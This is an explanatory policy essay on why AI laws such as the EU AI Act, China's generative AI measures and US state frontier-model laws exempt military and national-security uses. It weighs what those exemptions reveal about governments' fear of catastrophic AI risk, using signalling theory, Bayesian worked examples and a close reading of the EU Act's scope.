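# Military and national-security exemptions in AI laws and what they reveal about state intentions

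## What the exemptions cover and what is inferred from them

A military or national-security exemption is a provision or scope limit that leaves military, national-security or other state AI outside an AI law. Such exemptions are common. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) found exemptions for military and related uses in the most wide-ranging and robust AI rules worldwide.

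Some observers treat the exemptions as evidence of what governments fear. AI laws deal with two broad kinds of danger, commercial harms and catastrophic capability. Commercial harms come from AI products and services on the market, and include unsafe products, fraud, discrimination and unlawful content. Catastrophic capability is an AI system's ability to cause or enable mass death or comparable damage, or to escape human control, whoever owns the system. These observers conclude that a government that regulates companies but exempts its own programmes must be worried about commercial harms and not about catastrophic capability.

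### The three leading cases

The EU AI Act (2024) was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies and public bodies that develop AI systems or use them professionally, along with importers, distributors and manufacturers that build AI into their products. It also applies to foreign firms when their systems reach the EU market or when people in the Union use the output. *Article 2* excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a private contractor, a ministry or any other entity does the work. Because the purpose must be exclusive, dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, fall under the Act when they are used for civilian purposes. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) pointed out that, because of the exclusion,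 a European laboratory that refused a military use of its model would have only its contract to rely on.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services date from 10 July 2023. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with six other central regulators, and they govern services such as ChatGPT that are provided to the public of mainland China. They therefore apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to that public. They do not cover research, in-house industrial uses, or a model that an army builds for itself.

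The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws, but several states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect the same day as New York's. The laws regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties mostly concern disclosure. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models, and notify the state of serious incidents.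 All three states define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### Three ways of exempting

The EU used an express exclusion, in which the legislature names what the law leaves out. The American state laws contain a narrower one. Their clause on federal activity removes certain risks from a definition but does not exempt any company from the law, so a developer that supplies the Pentagon still has to publish its framework.

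A law's scope can also exclude military and intelligence uses without mentioning them. China's Measures apply to services for the public, so they do not cover military systems. New York's law is a smaller example. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces its definition of "person", which lists individuals, firms and associations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A government laboratory that trained a frontier model would not fit this definition.

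The remaining possibility is that a law does not specify whether it covers government bodies. California also defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, but the list of definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, has no entry for "person". General rules of interpretation would have to settle whether the word could include a government laboratory.

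These differences affect how much an exemption reveals. An express exclusion shows at least that somebody considered the matter. For example, the California State Assembly's committee analysis lists lawful federal activity among the exemptions added as the bill was amended. A limit of scope may be only a by-product of the law's purpose. Restaurant hygiene rules also leave out army kitchens, but that doesn't show that the government thinks soldiers face no risk of food poisoning. Still, the purpose was itself a choice, since a government alarmed by the technology could have regulated the training of models instead of the sale of services. Silence is even weaker evidence, because the drafters may have overlooked the question or assumed that another rule settled it.

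### Why other governments want to know

*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes a domestic arena, where governments try to protect citizens from harmful AI, and an international one, where they use AI for their own security while trying not to frighten other states more than they intend. Evidence about the international arena is scarce, partly because showing a rival that a military system is harmless can mean revealing how it works. Brundage knew of no publicly reported evaluations of military systems. Statutes are public, so foreign observers are tempted to infer a state's thinking about international security from what it does at home.

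People who infer a rival state's intentions from its exemptions hope to find out whether that state would accept limits on itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between two states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In the paper's example, a state sees a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. That state does best if both sides hold back, but if its rival races, it does better to race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

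*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a state's fear of losing control of the system as a number, *C*. This is the harm the state believes that loss would cause, on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing to maximise safety carries none. A simplified case with these figures shows the effect of *C*. Two states are equally capable, the loser of the race gets nothing, and a state that races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first.

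- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
- If one races while the other pauses, the racer can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*.
- If both race, each can expect 0.425 − 0.15*C*.
- A state that pauses while its rival races can expect −0.15*C*, since the catastrophe would reach it too.

Racing against a pausing rival is better than pausing only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is greater than 0.5, so *C* must be below about 2.3. A government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good will therefore race whatever its rival does. One that thinks it would be three times as bad will pause, provided it expects its rival to pause too. The full model also varies the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In that model, a high enough *C* makes pausing the better choice even against a rival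 that races.

No state can observe another's *C*. A state that overestimates it may pause alone and lose, while one that underestimates it may race against a government that would gladly have stopped. A government that fears the technology itself is a more likely partner for mutual limits than one that only polices its market, so it is useful to have clues about which kind a government is.

People already look for such clues in domestic AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether the Chinese AI safety institute that opened in February 2025 signals a national commitment or is mostly talk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on Chinese regulation, predicts that American leaders will discount Beijing's speeches on safety while Chinese companies lag behind American ones in safety practice and transparency. It suggests that binding rules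 at least as strong as California's would be a "signal of seriousness". This reasoning raises the question of whether gaps in such rules should count against a government.

### The inference

According to the argument from the exemptions, a government that believed a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a pathogen, or could escape its operators' control, would bind its army as well as its companies, because neither danger depends on who owns the model. If anything, the army's copy is more worrying, since it may be connected to weapons, secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding its faults, and pressure from an adversary is a constant reason to cut corners. On this argument, a government that binds only its companies does not really believe in the danger and wants the law to create an orderly market.

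California's law seems to be the clearest example of the puzzle. The legislature lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns in its findings, but the statute excludes risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, even if they could kill fifty people.

The argument is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Roussel and colleagues treat an uncontrolled system as a public harm that falls on developer and rival alike, so owning the system is no protection. A model that can plan cyberattacks, by contrast, is a weapon for the army that has it, and that army's government sees the danger in other people having one. A government can therefore believe completely in that capability and still exempt its army, just as it lets its army own artillery but forbids citizens to.

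The argument makes two further assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that the body that wrote the law had the power to bind the army. The second is that a government that wanted to restrain its army would do so publicly in this law, rather than through an order or a procurement rule. Each weak point in the argument allows a different reading of the exemptions.

### Four readings and what each predicts

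The commercial-harm reading accepts the inference. If it is right, the government's other behaviour should also follow the market. Its demands on companies should concern content, discrimination and faulty products, and it should take little interest in a very capable model that no customer can buy. Any rules inside the armed forces should be about whether equipment works and what it costs. Some conduct fits this reading. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and, TNW reported, suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. But Michael speaks for a federal department, and state legislatures wrote the exemption that covers it.

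Chinese documents fit the commercial-harm reading less well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risks in more depth than the first, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that the framework mentions AI help with weapons of mass destruction and models that replicate themselves out of control. It also says that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A government that thought only about its market would have had little reason to write these documents, but they are modest evidence because frameworks and plans take little effort to write.

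On the wrong-hands reading, the government fears the capability only when firms, criminals or rivals hold it. We would then expect it to make companies test their models for help with biological weapons, to guard against theft of the models and to control exports, while advancing its own programmes with few limits. We would also expect it to favour international agreements that keep the technology from terrorists, but to show little enthusiasm for any that applied to itself. The wrong-hands and commercial-harm readings lead us to expect the same thing of the army, so we can distinguish them by looking at what the government asks of companies. Michael's wish to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way" is consistent with both.

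On the separate-rules reading, the government fears the capability wherever it is used and restrains its own programmes by other means, often secret ones. If so, there should be directives, tests before deployment, and officials with the authority and staff to stop a system, and at least some of this should be visible from outside. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two presidential directives of June 2026 that are meant to speed up the national-security establishment's adoption of advanced models but also contain guardrails, including protections against releasing models with undetected flaws. For Europe, Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de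 facto mandatory".

This reading has two problems. First, secrecy makes it hard to disprove, because its defenders can say that any missing rule is classified. Second, many military rules exist to make equipment reliable. A standard that keeps a targeting system from crashing is little evidence of whether anyone fears what a much more capable system might do. The reading would be supported by rules that restrict a system because of what it can do.

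According to the no-power reading, the exemption is not evidence of fear, because the legislature had no legal power over the programmes. California, for example, has no authority over the Pentagon, and the EU AI Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. If this reading is right, legislatures should regulate up to the limit of their powers and exempt only what lies beyond it. Where a legislature stopped short of that limit, lack of power cannot be the whole explanation. Whether the EU stopped short is open to dispute. A post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, suggests that the national-security exception is out of line with EU case law, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) calls the exemption a design choice that member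 states led by France pushed for.

More than one reading can be true of the same state. A defence ministry might trust itself with biological weapons and fear only that they will reach the wrong hands, yet keep strict internal rules against loss of control because it does not trust itself to avoid that. A foreign government deciding how to approach the state would start differently under each reading. A state that fears only commercial harms has to be persuaded that the danger exists. One that fears the wrong hands may agree to stop the technology from spreading, and one with separate rules can be asked to show some of them. If the legislature lacked the power to cover military uses, the foreign government would need to talk to the part of the state that has it.

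## How much an exemption can reveal: signalling theory and a worked example

To decide between the four readings, an observer has to infer a hidden motive from a public act. Scholars of international relations have long studied how states do this, mostly in connection with arms and war. They call the hidden motive or belief a state's type and look for acts that one type would choose and another would avoid. If both types would act the same way, an observer can't use the act to tell them apart.

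### Signals, indices and costs

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, distinguishes signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, an actor can send signals with little effort or sacrifice, while indices are hard to fake because faking them would demand too much or because they are too much a part of what the actor is. A diplomat's assurance is a signal. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives social unrest as an example of an index. A rival state is unlikely to stage unrest to mislead anyone, but an observer will treat it as a warning only if they believe that troubled governments start wars abroad.

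An exemption is more like an index than a signal, because its drafters are normally writing for courts and agencies at home. But an index is only as good as the theory behind it, and the theory here, that governments exempt their armies because they do not fear the technology, is the point in dispute. A government also gives up almost nothing by leaving the army out of a law. Yarhi-Milo explains that the costly-signalling approach rests on the intuition that an action requiring no sacrifice provides no credible information about a state's plans, because benign and malign states could equally take it. By this standard, a law that did cover the army would be much more informative.

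*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that their own citizens would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these costs differ in when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost, two of which earlier work had not treated separately. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

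| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example in an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge in the law to bring the army under its testing rules by a fixed date |
| Sunk | Now | No | A test centre for military models, which the government builds before the law takes effect |
| Installment | Later | No | A permanent inspectorate that counts the chips in military data centres every year |
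| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state can recover the cost | A rule that the army buy models whose workings people can inspect, which cost more at first but make the promised safety checks cheaper |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. He estimates the specialised infrastructure at $384 million, a sunk cost, and maintenance at about $260 million a year, the installment cost. His examples of reducible costs include the fallout shelters that President Kennedy planned during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The shelters did little for the army's chances in battle, but they would have made a war less harmful to civilians, which made the threat to fight more believable. A particular weakness of installment costs is that the state may stop paying them. A later parliament could close the inspectorate in the table by cutting its budget.

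CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds of cost to AI. It counts licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. This is partly misleading for a law that covers only companies, because the companies pay most of the costs. The government pays for the registry and perhaps loses some economic growth. Passing such a law shows that the government is willing to burden its industry, but not that it would accept a similar burden on its army.

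*Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, examines when foreigners can learn from a leader's choices at home. It finds that a domestic choice can affect a reputation for resolve as much as fighting in a past crisis did, if the leader cares enough about it and its costs resemble those of war. The paper is about the willingness to fight, but a similar test seems reasonable for the willingness to hold back. A law that delays a chatbot's launch has costs quite unlike those of delaying a weapon, so foreign observers can learn little from it about military restraint.

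### Reassurance

Fearon and Quek write mainly about threats. A government that applied its AI law to its own army would be trying to reassure others that it will hold back. As Yoder and Haynes explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Charles Glaser and other scholars argue that states can show benign intentions by reducing their forces or investing in mainly defensive weapons. An expansionist state gives up more by taking these steps, because it loses the means of conquest it wanted.

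Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) found that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In the version of his model that Yoder and Haynes describe, two states play two rounds, deciding simultaneously in each whether to cooperate. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from taking advantage of a partner that cooperates. For a hostile state, these values are reversed. Either type loses 1 if it alone cooperates, and both states get 0 if neither does. The first round can have higher or lower stakes than the second.

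Suppose each state sees only a 20% chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, cooperation in the first round identifies a benign state only if that round's stakes are between 40% and 67% of the second round's. Below 40%, hostile states also have a reason to cooperate, to win trust and exploit it later. Above 67%, cooperation is too risky even for benign states.

AI laws tend to miss this middle range, in which cooperation is informative. A law that binds only companies puts little of military value at stake, so a government of any type can pass it. If the law also bound the army, it would put a great deal at stake, and even a government that sincerely feared the technology might refuse to pass it because its rival would not follow. A more limited step, such as publishing the safety tests for one class of military system, would come closer to the middle range. Offensive realists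 doubt that states can often find such a step, and laboratory experiments give both sides some support.

### The models in *Demonstrating Restraint*

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. They consider how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use such systems to threaten their survival. Unconvinced rivals might start a preventive war while they still could.

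In their models, state A is on course to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating state B, or aggressive and gains *V*. A first chooses a signal with cost *m*. B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses *w*, or waits. If B waits, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to dominate B. If dominated, B loses *L*, which is greater than *w*.

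The result depends on the kind of cost:

- **Sunk and installment costs** cannot separate the two types. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding war, since it gets the chance to dominate later. It will therefore match any payment that a restrained state is willing to make.
- **Tied hands** can keep the peace if *m* is at least as large as *V*. A pays *m* only if it dominates B, so even an aggressive A holds back.
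- **Reducible costs** work under the same condition. A hands over *m* at the start and recovers it by leaving B alone.

When tied hands or reducible costs work this way, both types send the same signal and behave the same afterwards, so B is safe but still does not know which type it faces. Tied hands reveal A's type only under stricter conditions, in which an aggressive A would rather fight at once than pretend to be restrained. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 10 from domination and lose 4 from war. A penalty of 10 is enough to restrain it, but revealing its type requires a penalty of at least 14. A must also expect to lose at least 4 by leaving its advantage unused, for instance because B might catch up.

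Patell and Guest describe two problems that are especially serious for AI. The power-shift problem is that the signal has to remain credible even after A becomes much stronger. A fine that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich, and foreign disapproval may hardly matter to a country that no longer needs partners. The type-shift problem is that motives change as leaders come and go, or as dominance comes within reach. They let *p* stand for the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it acquires the advantage. If the penalty is too small to stop such a state, B will wait only if *p* is no greater than *w*/*L*. For example, if domination would be five times as bad for B as war, B attacks if it thinks *p* is above 20%.

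The hidden type in these models is the wish to dominate, whereas the argument from exemptions is about fear of the technology. A government could have both, but the point about imitation also applies to fear. A law that binds only companies barely burdens the military programme, so *m* is close to zero, and a government that sees no catastrophic danger can pass the law as easily as one that does. It may also find the law useful if companies have to tell the state what their models can do.

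An AI law that exempts the military can still hold it back a little, because armies buy AI from companies. Patell and Guest mention the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had a ceiling of $200 million. A strict limit on training large models would slow these suppliers and therefore the army, so a government that accepted the delay would have given something up. The disclosure duties in the American state laws are much lighter, and publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to hold back a military programme.

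The same two problems also weaken the signal from a law that does cover the army. A state gives up little by binding military AI while the systems are weak, and a later legislature can repeal the law once they become valuable. Executive orders are even easier to undo. Before the American election of November 2024, Brundage noted that Donald Trump had indicated he would reverse President Biden's order requiring safety information from AI developers. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A foreign observer who had treated the order as evidence of lasting American concern would have had to reconsider within fifteen months of its signing.

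Patell and Guest think reassurance may still work. It is hardest when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Real rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. Several modest measures together might then be enough to prevent a war, even though none alone would settle the question of motive.

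### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far an observer should change a belief after seeing evidence. The observer expresses the original belief as odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

The hypothesis is that a government fears catastrophic capability in any hands, including its own army's. All the figures are illustrative. The observer starts with a 0.40 probability that the hypothesis is true. If it is true, there is a 0.90 chance that the government exempts its army anyway. It may distrust its rivals, have separate military rules, or lack the legal power to do otherwise. Another reason, Brundage suggests, is that a military able to prove itself harmless may still decide that doing so would limit its flexibility too much. If the hypothesis is false,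 the chance of an exemption is 0.98.

Out of 1,000 such governments, 400 have the fear and 600 do not. Of the 400 with the fear, 360 exempt their armies and 40 do not. Of the 600 without it, 588 exempt theirs and 12 do not. An observer who sees an exemption knows that the government is one of 948, of which 360 have the fear, so the observer's belief that it has the fear falls from 0.40 to about 0.38. If the government covers its army, it is one of 52, of which 40 have the fear, so the belief rises to about 0.77.

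An exemption multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, while covering the army multiplies them by 0.10/0.02, or 5. An observer who started with a different belief would still learn little from an exemption. A belief of 0.80 would fall to 0.79, and one of 0.10 to 0.09.

More generally, when nearly every government does something, an observer can learn little from seeing one of them do it. Suppose that 95 of 100 governments exempt their armies and that 40 of the 100 fear the capability in any hands. Even if all five governments without an exemption were fearful, 35 of the other 95 would be fearful too. Seeing an exemption therefore could not lower the observer's belief that a government is fearful from 0.40 to below 35/95, or about 0.37. The observer could learn much more from a law that covered the army, because such a law would be rare.

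Different assumptions give different results:

| Chance of exemption if the government has the fear | Chance of exemption if it does not | Belief after an exemption | Belief after a law that covers the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The inference from exemptions works towards the bottom of the table. To bring the belief down to 0.10, we would have to assume that only about one in six fearful governments would exempt its army. That might be reasonable for a government that clearly had the power to bind its army, had no separate rules for it and faced no serious military rival. It would be more reasonable if the government also normally applied its civilian safety laws to the army when it considered a technology dangerous, because an exemption for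 AI would then depart from its usual practice.

The figure of 0.77 depends heavily on the first row's assumption that only 2% of governments without the fear cover their armies. The second row raises that share to 5%. These governments might cover their armies because parliament distrusts the generals, or because nobody outside can check whether the army complies, so the law would barely constrain it. The belief after such a law then rises only to 0.57, while the belief after an exemption hardly changes. A law that covered the army would be strong evidence only if it were difficult to evade.

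When one government exempts its army in several laws, the exemptions are unlikely to be separate decisions. Once the government has settled on wording that leaves out its army, its drafters can copy it into the next law, and each copy adds little new evidence. Ten separate decisions, each with a ratio of 0.92, would lower the belief from 0.40 to about 0.22, but ten exemptions copied from the same wording would lower it by much less.

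Even a successful inference would not establish the commercial-harm reading, because the wrong-hands reading also predicts that the army will be exempt. Suppose the observer gives each reading a probability of 0.30, and an exemption has a 0.98 chance under either. An exemption then raises each reading's probability from 0.30 to 0.31. If only 30% of fearful governments would exempt their armies, as in the fourth row, both probabilities rise to about 0.42, so the two readings remain equally likely.

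### Who is the sender?

Signalling models normally assume that one actor has the motive, chooses the act and bears the consequences. With AI laws, different bodies often fill these roles. California has no authority over the Pentagon, so its legislature would probably exclude lawful federal activity whether the Pentagon feared the technology or was indifferent to it. The chance of an exemption is then close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief about the Pentagon stays at 0.40. At most, the exclusion reveals something about what California's legislators thought or the legal advice they received.

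The European case is less clear. The EU has no army of its own to exempt, but the national governments that command Europe's armies helped to write the exemption through the Council, which adopted the AI Act together with the European Parliament. The text was a compromise among 27 governments and the Parliament, so a government that wanted a narrower exemption could have lost the argument. Each government's position in the negotiations is therefore better evidence of its motives than the final wording.

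The dispute over the EU's legal powers also weakens the inference. In the fourth row of the table, an exemption lowers the belief from 0.40 to 0.17. Suppose there is an even chance that the legislature had no power to cover the army and would therefore have exempted it whatever anyone feared. The chance of an exemption is then 0.65 if the fear is present and 0.99 if it is not, so the belief falls only to 0.30. This doubt removes more than half of the effect, even with figures chosen to favour the inference.

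China comes closest to having a single sender. The regulators that issued its generative AI rules do not command the army, but both answer to the leadership of the Communist Party. An observer can therefore more reasonably ask why the leadership restrained civilian uses of AI and not military ones. Even so, a cyberspace regulator may simply have written rules for the area it already supervised.

Foreign governments may not make these distinctions. Patell and Guest quote Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Observers who do not separate a company from a government might easily attribute a Californian law to Washington. They could then take the federal exclusion as a deliberate American statement, even though no federal official had decided on it.

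Evidence about the Pentagon's intentions has to come from bodies that control it. Patell and Guest suggest several steps for the federal government, some of them concerning special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most secret projects. In the most restricted of these, the Secretary of Defense can limit reporting to a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. The Pentagon could rule out this status for weapons derived from AI, or declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Either step would give up some of its own secrecy or freedom of action, which a state legislature cannot do on its behalf. Patell and Guest add that a rival might also take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were coming.

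## The text of the EU AI Act

The no-power reading of the EU's exemption depends on whether the Union could have bound its members' armies, a question the wording of the AI Act helps to answer. Article 2(3) contains the exemption, and Recital 24 gives the reasons for it. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the law, but recitals create no duties.

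### Article 2(3), sentence by sentence

Under the first sentence, the Act "does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law". This adds little, since the Union can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Act also may not "in any event" affect the member states' competences, or legal powers, over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. The words "in any event" mean that this holds even where a subject falls under Union law.

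The second sentence excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use or for one's own use, so the term also covers software that an organisation builds for itself. The exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the system is for these purposes, so a system that is exempt when an army uses it can fall under the Act when the police use it. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence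 practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the exclusion can also cover private companies that carry out national-security tasks for a state.

The third sentence exempts systems that never enter the Union but whose output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Without it, the Act could have covered an American company that analysed satellite pictures in Virginia for a European defence ministry, because the Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the Union.

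The guidelines take their definition of national security from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. That definition covers the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including protection against terrorism, but not road safety or the administration of justice. The Act still applies to ordinary police work and to the activities of Europol and of Frontex, the EU's border agency.

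### The reasons in Recital 24

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the article with its recitals. Recital 24 bases the national-security exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the operational needs of national-security work, and the national rules that already apply to it. It bases the defence exemption on Article 4(2) too, and on the fact that the defence policies of the Union and its member states are subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group, had already found this argument in a Council draft.

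Article 4(2) is a firmer basis for excluding national security than for excluding defence. It requires the Union to respect the essential functions of its member states, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security, but it calls only national security their sole responsibility. The duty to respect a state function does not by itself rule out legislation, since the Act regulates the police in detail although they maintain law and order. Armies protect both territory and national security, and the Treaty does not settle how much of their work is the states' sole responsibility. The Treaty also forbids legislative acts in the common foreign and security policy, which includes defence, so the Union could not have used that policy to pass an AI law for armies.

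The appeal to international law is closer to the separate-rules reading, since it implies that other law already restrains military AI. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the treaties that would apply, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to a Geneva protocol of 2005. They doubt that the treaties deter anyone, because enforcement comes years later, if at all. The treaties also mainly govern how armies fight, so they would largely not cover a general-purpose model that escaped its operators' control during training in peacetime.

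National rules vary. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the intelligence service to ensure accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act requires of civilian systems. They are less confident about states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence rules partly because governments often do not publish them, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none at all.

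### A drone system that changes hands

If a company writes software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage and sells it only to an army, the Act covers neither the sale nor the army's use. Nobody therefore has to carry out a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and cybersecurity.

The army then lends the software to the border police, who use it for a month to look for smugglers. This is law enforcement, so the Act covers the software even though the loan is temporary. The border police must make sure it complies, and under the Commission's guidelines they must check this before they start using it. Constantino and van der Linden think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and need a CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU rules.

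The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Under those bans, the police could use the software to identify faces live on a public street only under a narrow exception, such as a search for an abducted person, and normally only with permission from a judge or an independent authority. The requirements for high-risk uses of this kind start later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the 2026 amendments, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original.

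A government could try to keep the loan outside the Act by describing border surveillance as national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou discusses this possibility in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The Court of Justice distinguishes a threat to national security, which is serious and specific, from the general and permanent risk of crime or unrest. Vogiatzoglou notes that a developer cannot apply this test when it puts a system on the market. The result could even change between flights, for example if an intelligence service asked the border police to follow a suspected saboteur.

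Finally, the company offers the software to mountain-rescue teams. Because this is a civilian purpose, the company must meet any duties that apply before the sale. If it sells the same product to the army, the product must still comply, but the army may use it for military purposes. An army that buys a purely civilian product and adapts it for war is also outside the Act.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that checks at the point of civilian use come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the system. In this example, the software's abilities stay the same, and the duties change only with its purpose. Tying duties to purpose is sensible if the main concern is wrongful arrest or discrimination, but it is poorly suited to a danger that depends on a system's abilities, regardless of who uses it.

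### The part of the Act that deals with catastrophe

The Act deals with catastrophic capability in Articles 51 to 55, which concern general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained core of an AI product, while a system also includes the software and tools that let the model act. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and developers can build them into many products.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples from Recital 110, including making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination and disinformation. The Commission's service desk for the Act adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine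 whether it is in this category.

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce these risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes restricted access as a typical way to reduce the risk of bioweapons. But it finds that the duties do not seem to apply to ESM3, a protein-design model, because the Act's definitions are ambiguous and the Commission interprets them narrowly. ESM3 was not built for military use, so this gap has nothing to do with exempting the military.

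The military exclusion may not cover the Act's rules on AI models. The second and third sentences of Article 2(3) mention only "AI systems". Two research exclusions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mention both systems and models, so the drafters could have included models in the military exclusion too.

A model can also fall outside the duties because Article 2(1) mentions only placing models on the market. By contrast, the Act applies to systems when someone places them on the market or puts them into service.

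| What happens to the model | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells it generally in the EU, and an army is one of the users | Yes, to the company, but the army's own use stays outside the Act |
| A company builds it for one defence ministry and supplies it to nobody else | Disputed |
| A defence ministry trains it and keeps it | Probably not, because there is no commercial supply |
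| A defence ministry trains it and a company later sells it to the public | Yes, once it reaches the market |

### A model built only for a defence ministry

The textual argument for covering the contractor in the second row is that a company selling a model to a ministry supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and that the military exclusion does not mention models. If this is right, the company would have to assess whether the model could help make a biological weapon or escape control, even though the Act would not apply to the military system that contains it.

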